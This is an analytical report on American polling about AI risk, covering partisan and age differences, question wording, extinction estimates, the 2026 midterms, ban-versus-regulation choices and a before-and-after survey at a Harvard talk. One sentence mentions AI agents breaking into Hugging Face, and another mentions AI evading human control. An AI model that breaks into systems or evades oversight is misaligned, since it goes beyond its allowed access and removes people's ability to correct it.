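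Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they are concerned about AI than in whether they are concerned. In March, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but the gap in the share who were very concerned was much larger. In AP-NORC polling, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. Even among Trump voters, slightly more told Politico that they wanted to pause AI (44%) than to keep building it (40%).

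### Young people, and people who use AI

Pew's flat line since 2023 conceals two large movements that cancel out. These are the shares of each age group who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among Americans under 30, who used to be the least worried age group and are now close to the most worried. Over the same period, it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, at 47%, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over.

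Much of the change among young people is probably about work. Quinnipiac found in March that 81% of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of people born before 1946. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. The change is therefore poor evidence that young people have become more afraid of extinction, a fear that the Politico poll found in every age group.

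People who use AI a lot view it more favorably than people who don't use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between Annenberg's two surveys, so some people may have stopped using it.

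People who say they know a lot about AI are more likely to worry about it. At the end of 2024, 36% of all Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very excited about AI, by 12% to 3%. As with the experts in Field's survey, it isn't clear whether the knowledge or the strong feelings came first.

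## How much do the polls tell us about what people want?

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% chose AI. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 42%.

These results don't contradict each other, because someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is likelier to kill everyone. Estimates of how many Americans fear AI range from a few per cent to over 70%, and much of the difference comes from the questions:

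| What people said about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| They worry at least a fair amount in daily life about its negative effects | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 28% |
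| It is somewhat or very likely to cause extinction, with no deadline | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| It could threaten civilisation | Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | 61% |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |

The 4% measures how AI ranks against other dangers. Suppose every American put the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 8% from AI. Nobody would choose AI from the list, even though they all thought it extremely dangerous. The results also depend on how many answers people can give. Only 8% chose a pandemic in the Rethink Priorities poll, but 26% did when YouGov let people choose up to three causes in August 2025.

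Answers also depend heavily on the time frame in the question. More than twice as many people thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. YouGov gave no time frame, so some of the 44% in its poll may have been thinking of the very distant future.

"Concerned" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a person thinks extinction is likely, thinks it would be terrible if it happened, or feels anxious about it. Rethink Priorities measured anxiety by asking people how much they worried in their daily lives about any kind of negative effect from AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. The highest figures in the table come from questions about what AI could do, and it is easier to agree that something could happen than to predict that it will.

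The way a poll describes AI can affect the results as much as the question does. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a few months later, 48% did. The two polls also offered different answer choices, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

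People might also hide their beliefs for fear of sounding hysterical or naive, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit their fear, but a simpler explanation is that they overestimated how worried others were, as the most worried forecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

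### Likely, but not a priority

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

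This is a gap between belief and salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues). Of every 100 voters, about 27 thought extinction likely, and about 2 of those 27 (7%) named AI as a top issue, compared with about 4 of the other 73 (5%). So voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to name it as a top issue. The figures are small and rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger.

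They also imply that about two-thirds of the voters who did put AI first or second didn't think extinction was likely. Many were probably worried about jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

Saying that the other quarter "don't care" is a little unfair. Voters could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay for food may put prices and health care first even if AI frightens them. They may also think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician could prevent it.

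Another possibility is that they don't quite believe it. Someone who expected AI to kill their children would probably rank it above petrol prices, so "likely" may sometimes express only a dislike of AI. The danger may also feel distant. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults, found that 49% thought AI highly risky for society but only 24% thought it highly risky for themselves. Extinction would kill everyone, so many of those who saw a high risk to society must have had other harms in mind.

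Jain expects opinion to move quickly once people feel the effects of AI in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. He compares this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

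The comparison works better for unemployment than for extinction, because voters can't react after an extinction and would have to react to a smaller disaster first. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make people care.

### Did voters care by November?

The Argument's poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the September warnings. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were a chance to see whether AI had become a bigger issue since then.

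The economy still came first in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), where about four in ten voters called it the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Nazworth's *Did Voters Care About Democracy?* (2026) gives the national exit poll figures as 39% and 33%, which leaves at most 28% for all other issues combined. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

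AI seems to have overtaken some older issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. An issue can rank above all three and still be far behind the cost of living.

AI affected the 2026 US midterms mainly through data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed building data centres in their community voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

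Many of them might have voted for Brown anyway. In June, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would have blocked a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, so opponents already leaned Democratic. People can also oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, without thinking about superintelligence.

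Voters also did not see the Democrats as the party to deal with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in mid-September that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on the issue. This was the only good result for Republicans in the poll, and they still lost Congress.

None of these polls repeated The Argument's question, so they can't show exactly how much of the gap has closed. AI has probably become more important to voters since June, but there is little sign that many of them chose a candidate because of the risk of extinction.

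### Ban it, pause it or regulate it?

People can want a policy without basing their vote on it. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, just before the elections, that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Whether those voters want a ban depends on the alternatives they are offered.

In June the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

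| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban over no regulation but only 21% chose it over standards, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote the figure that suits them. Both results make sense if most voters like standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. At least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. The ban was also temporary, covering systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

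In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This sounds a lot like the ban that only 21% chose over standards, but here people had only to agree or disagree, and hardly anyone wants companies to build machines they can't control. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically (84% and 83%), although Democrats are much more likely to say they are very worried about AI.

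The standards option required companies to have safeguards that would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Anyone who believed those safeguards would work had little reason to want a ban. Experts disagree about whether they would work on a superintelligence. So the survey shows that voters would rather have safe AI than no AI, but it doesn't show what they would choose if they thought standards would fail.

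In September, too, neutral pollsters found less support for stopping when people could choose to slow down instead.

Most people seem to want AI with a human in charge. In March, Quinnipiac University asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than people. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human.

### Does it matter who runs the poll?

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter rules on AI, so readers have reason to check their poll questions carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from late September and early October 2025. In that survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop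 it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Many people would not have understood the questions without these, but the descriptions also made it clear that the subject was machines that outdo humans. One answer option, waiting until scientists agree that superhuman AI is safe, was very close to what the institute demanded in its public statement that month.

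The Wisconsin survey, conducted at almost the same time, found much more favourable views of AI. Eom and colleagues found that 61% supported research involving AI. Only 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI whatever its potential benefits, and 50% disagreed. But their description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces and apps that recommend films. Someone could support all of those and still want to ban superintelligence, so the two surveys are compatible.

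Several 2023 polls about the open letter calling for a six-month pause provide a better test of biased wording. YouGov found between 58% and 61% support, depending on the version, and told people in one version that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed, included the opposing view of other technology leaders, and found 51% support and 25% opposition. Balance alone doesn't explain the lower support, because YouGov still found 60% support in a version that included a short statement of opposition.

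If more neutral wording typically lowers support for a proposal by about ten points, the Future of Life Institute would still have found a small majority against building superhuman AI for now. Campaign groups don't always get the most dramatic results. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, a combined 77% wanted to slow AI down or stop it.

Claims about particular groups of people need more caution. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. The same month, Pew found a gap of just four points between adults under 30 and those over 65. The Wisconsin survey found the reverse pattern, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 rating AI highly risky for society, compared with 44% of the oldest group. The samples, age bands and questions all differ, so a headline about young people's fear of AI may depend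 mostly on which poll it is based on.

### Experts and other countries

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The University College London survey found a similar difference in optimism.

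Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, or because they are among those most likely to benefit from it. Either way, their optimism is weak evidence of what they think about extinction, since many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey also took the worst outcome seriously. Pew found that most of both groups, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

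Americans are gloomier about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. China stood out in an earlier Ipsos survey, cited in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. In that survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

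Ipsos runs these surveys online, and its respondents in China tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. People who like AI products may still fear superintelligence. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the Chinese public would support an international slowdown, which matters because American officials often cite China as the reason not to have one.

### An evening at Harvard

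Most people who answer polls about extinction have never heard anyone argue the case at length. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to hear Nate Soares do so at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

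The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but people could choose from only seven wide bands, so a few changed answers were enough to move it.

Newcomers changed their minds the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
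|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the last row means very little. The rest of the pattern makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from spending an hour on them. The pattern also fits Field's experiment, in which a short warning barely changed the opinions of AI experts.

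The audience was far from typical, even for Harvard. Before the event, 93% of these 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. Two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who think the idea is silly were less likely to come, and they might have been much harder to persuade.

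Participants also filled in the second survey straight after listening to Soares, one of the study's two authors. The survey was anonymous, but some may still have felt they ought to give a higher number, and the effect may have worn off within a week. Participants also had to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so their answers aren't forecasts of what will happen if governments step in.

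The study is therefore decent evidence that an hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried, but weak evidence about its effect on other people. It can't show whether the newcomers were right to be persuaded, since a good speaker on the other side might have persuaded them just as strongly of the opposite. Researchers could learn more by choosing people at random, sending half of them to hear a sceptic, and asking everyone again a few months later.
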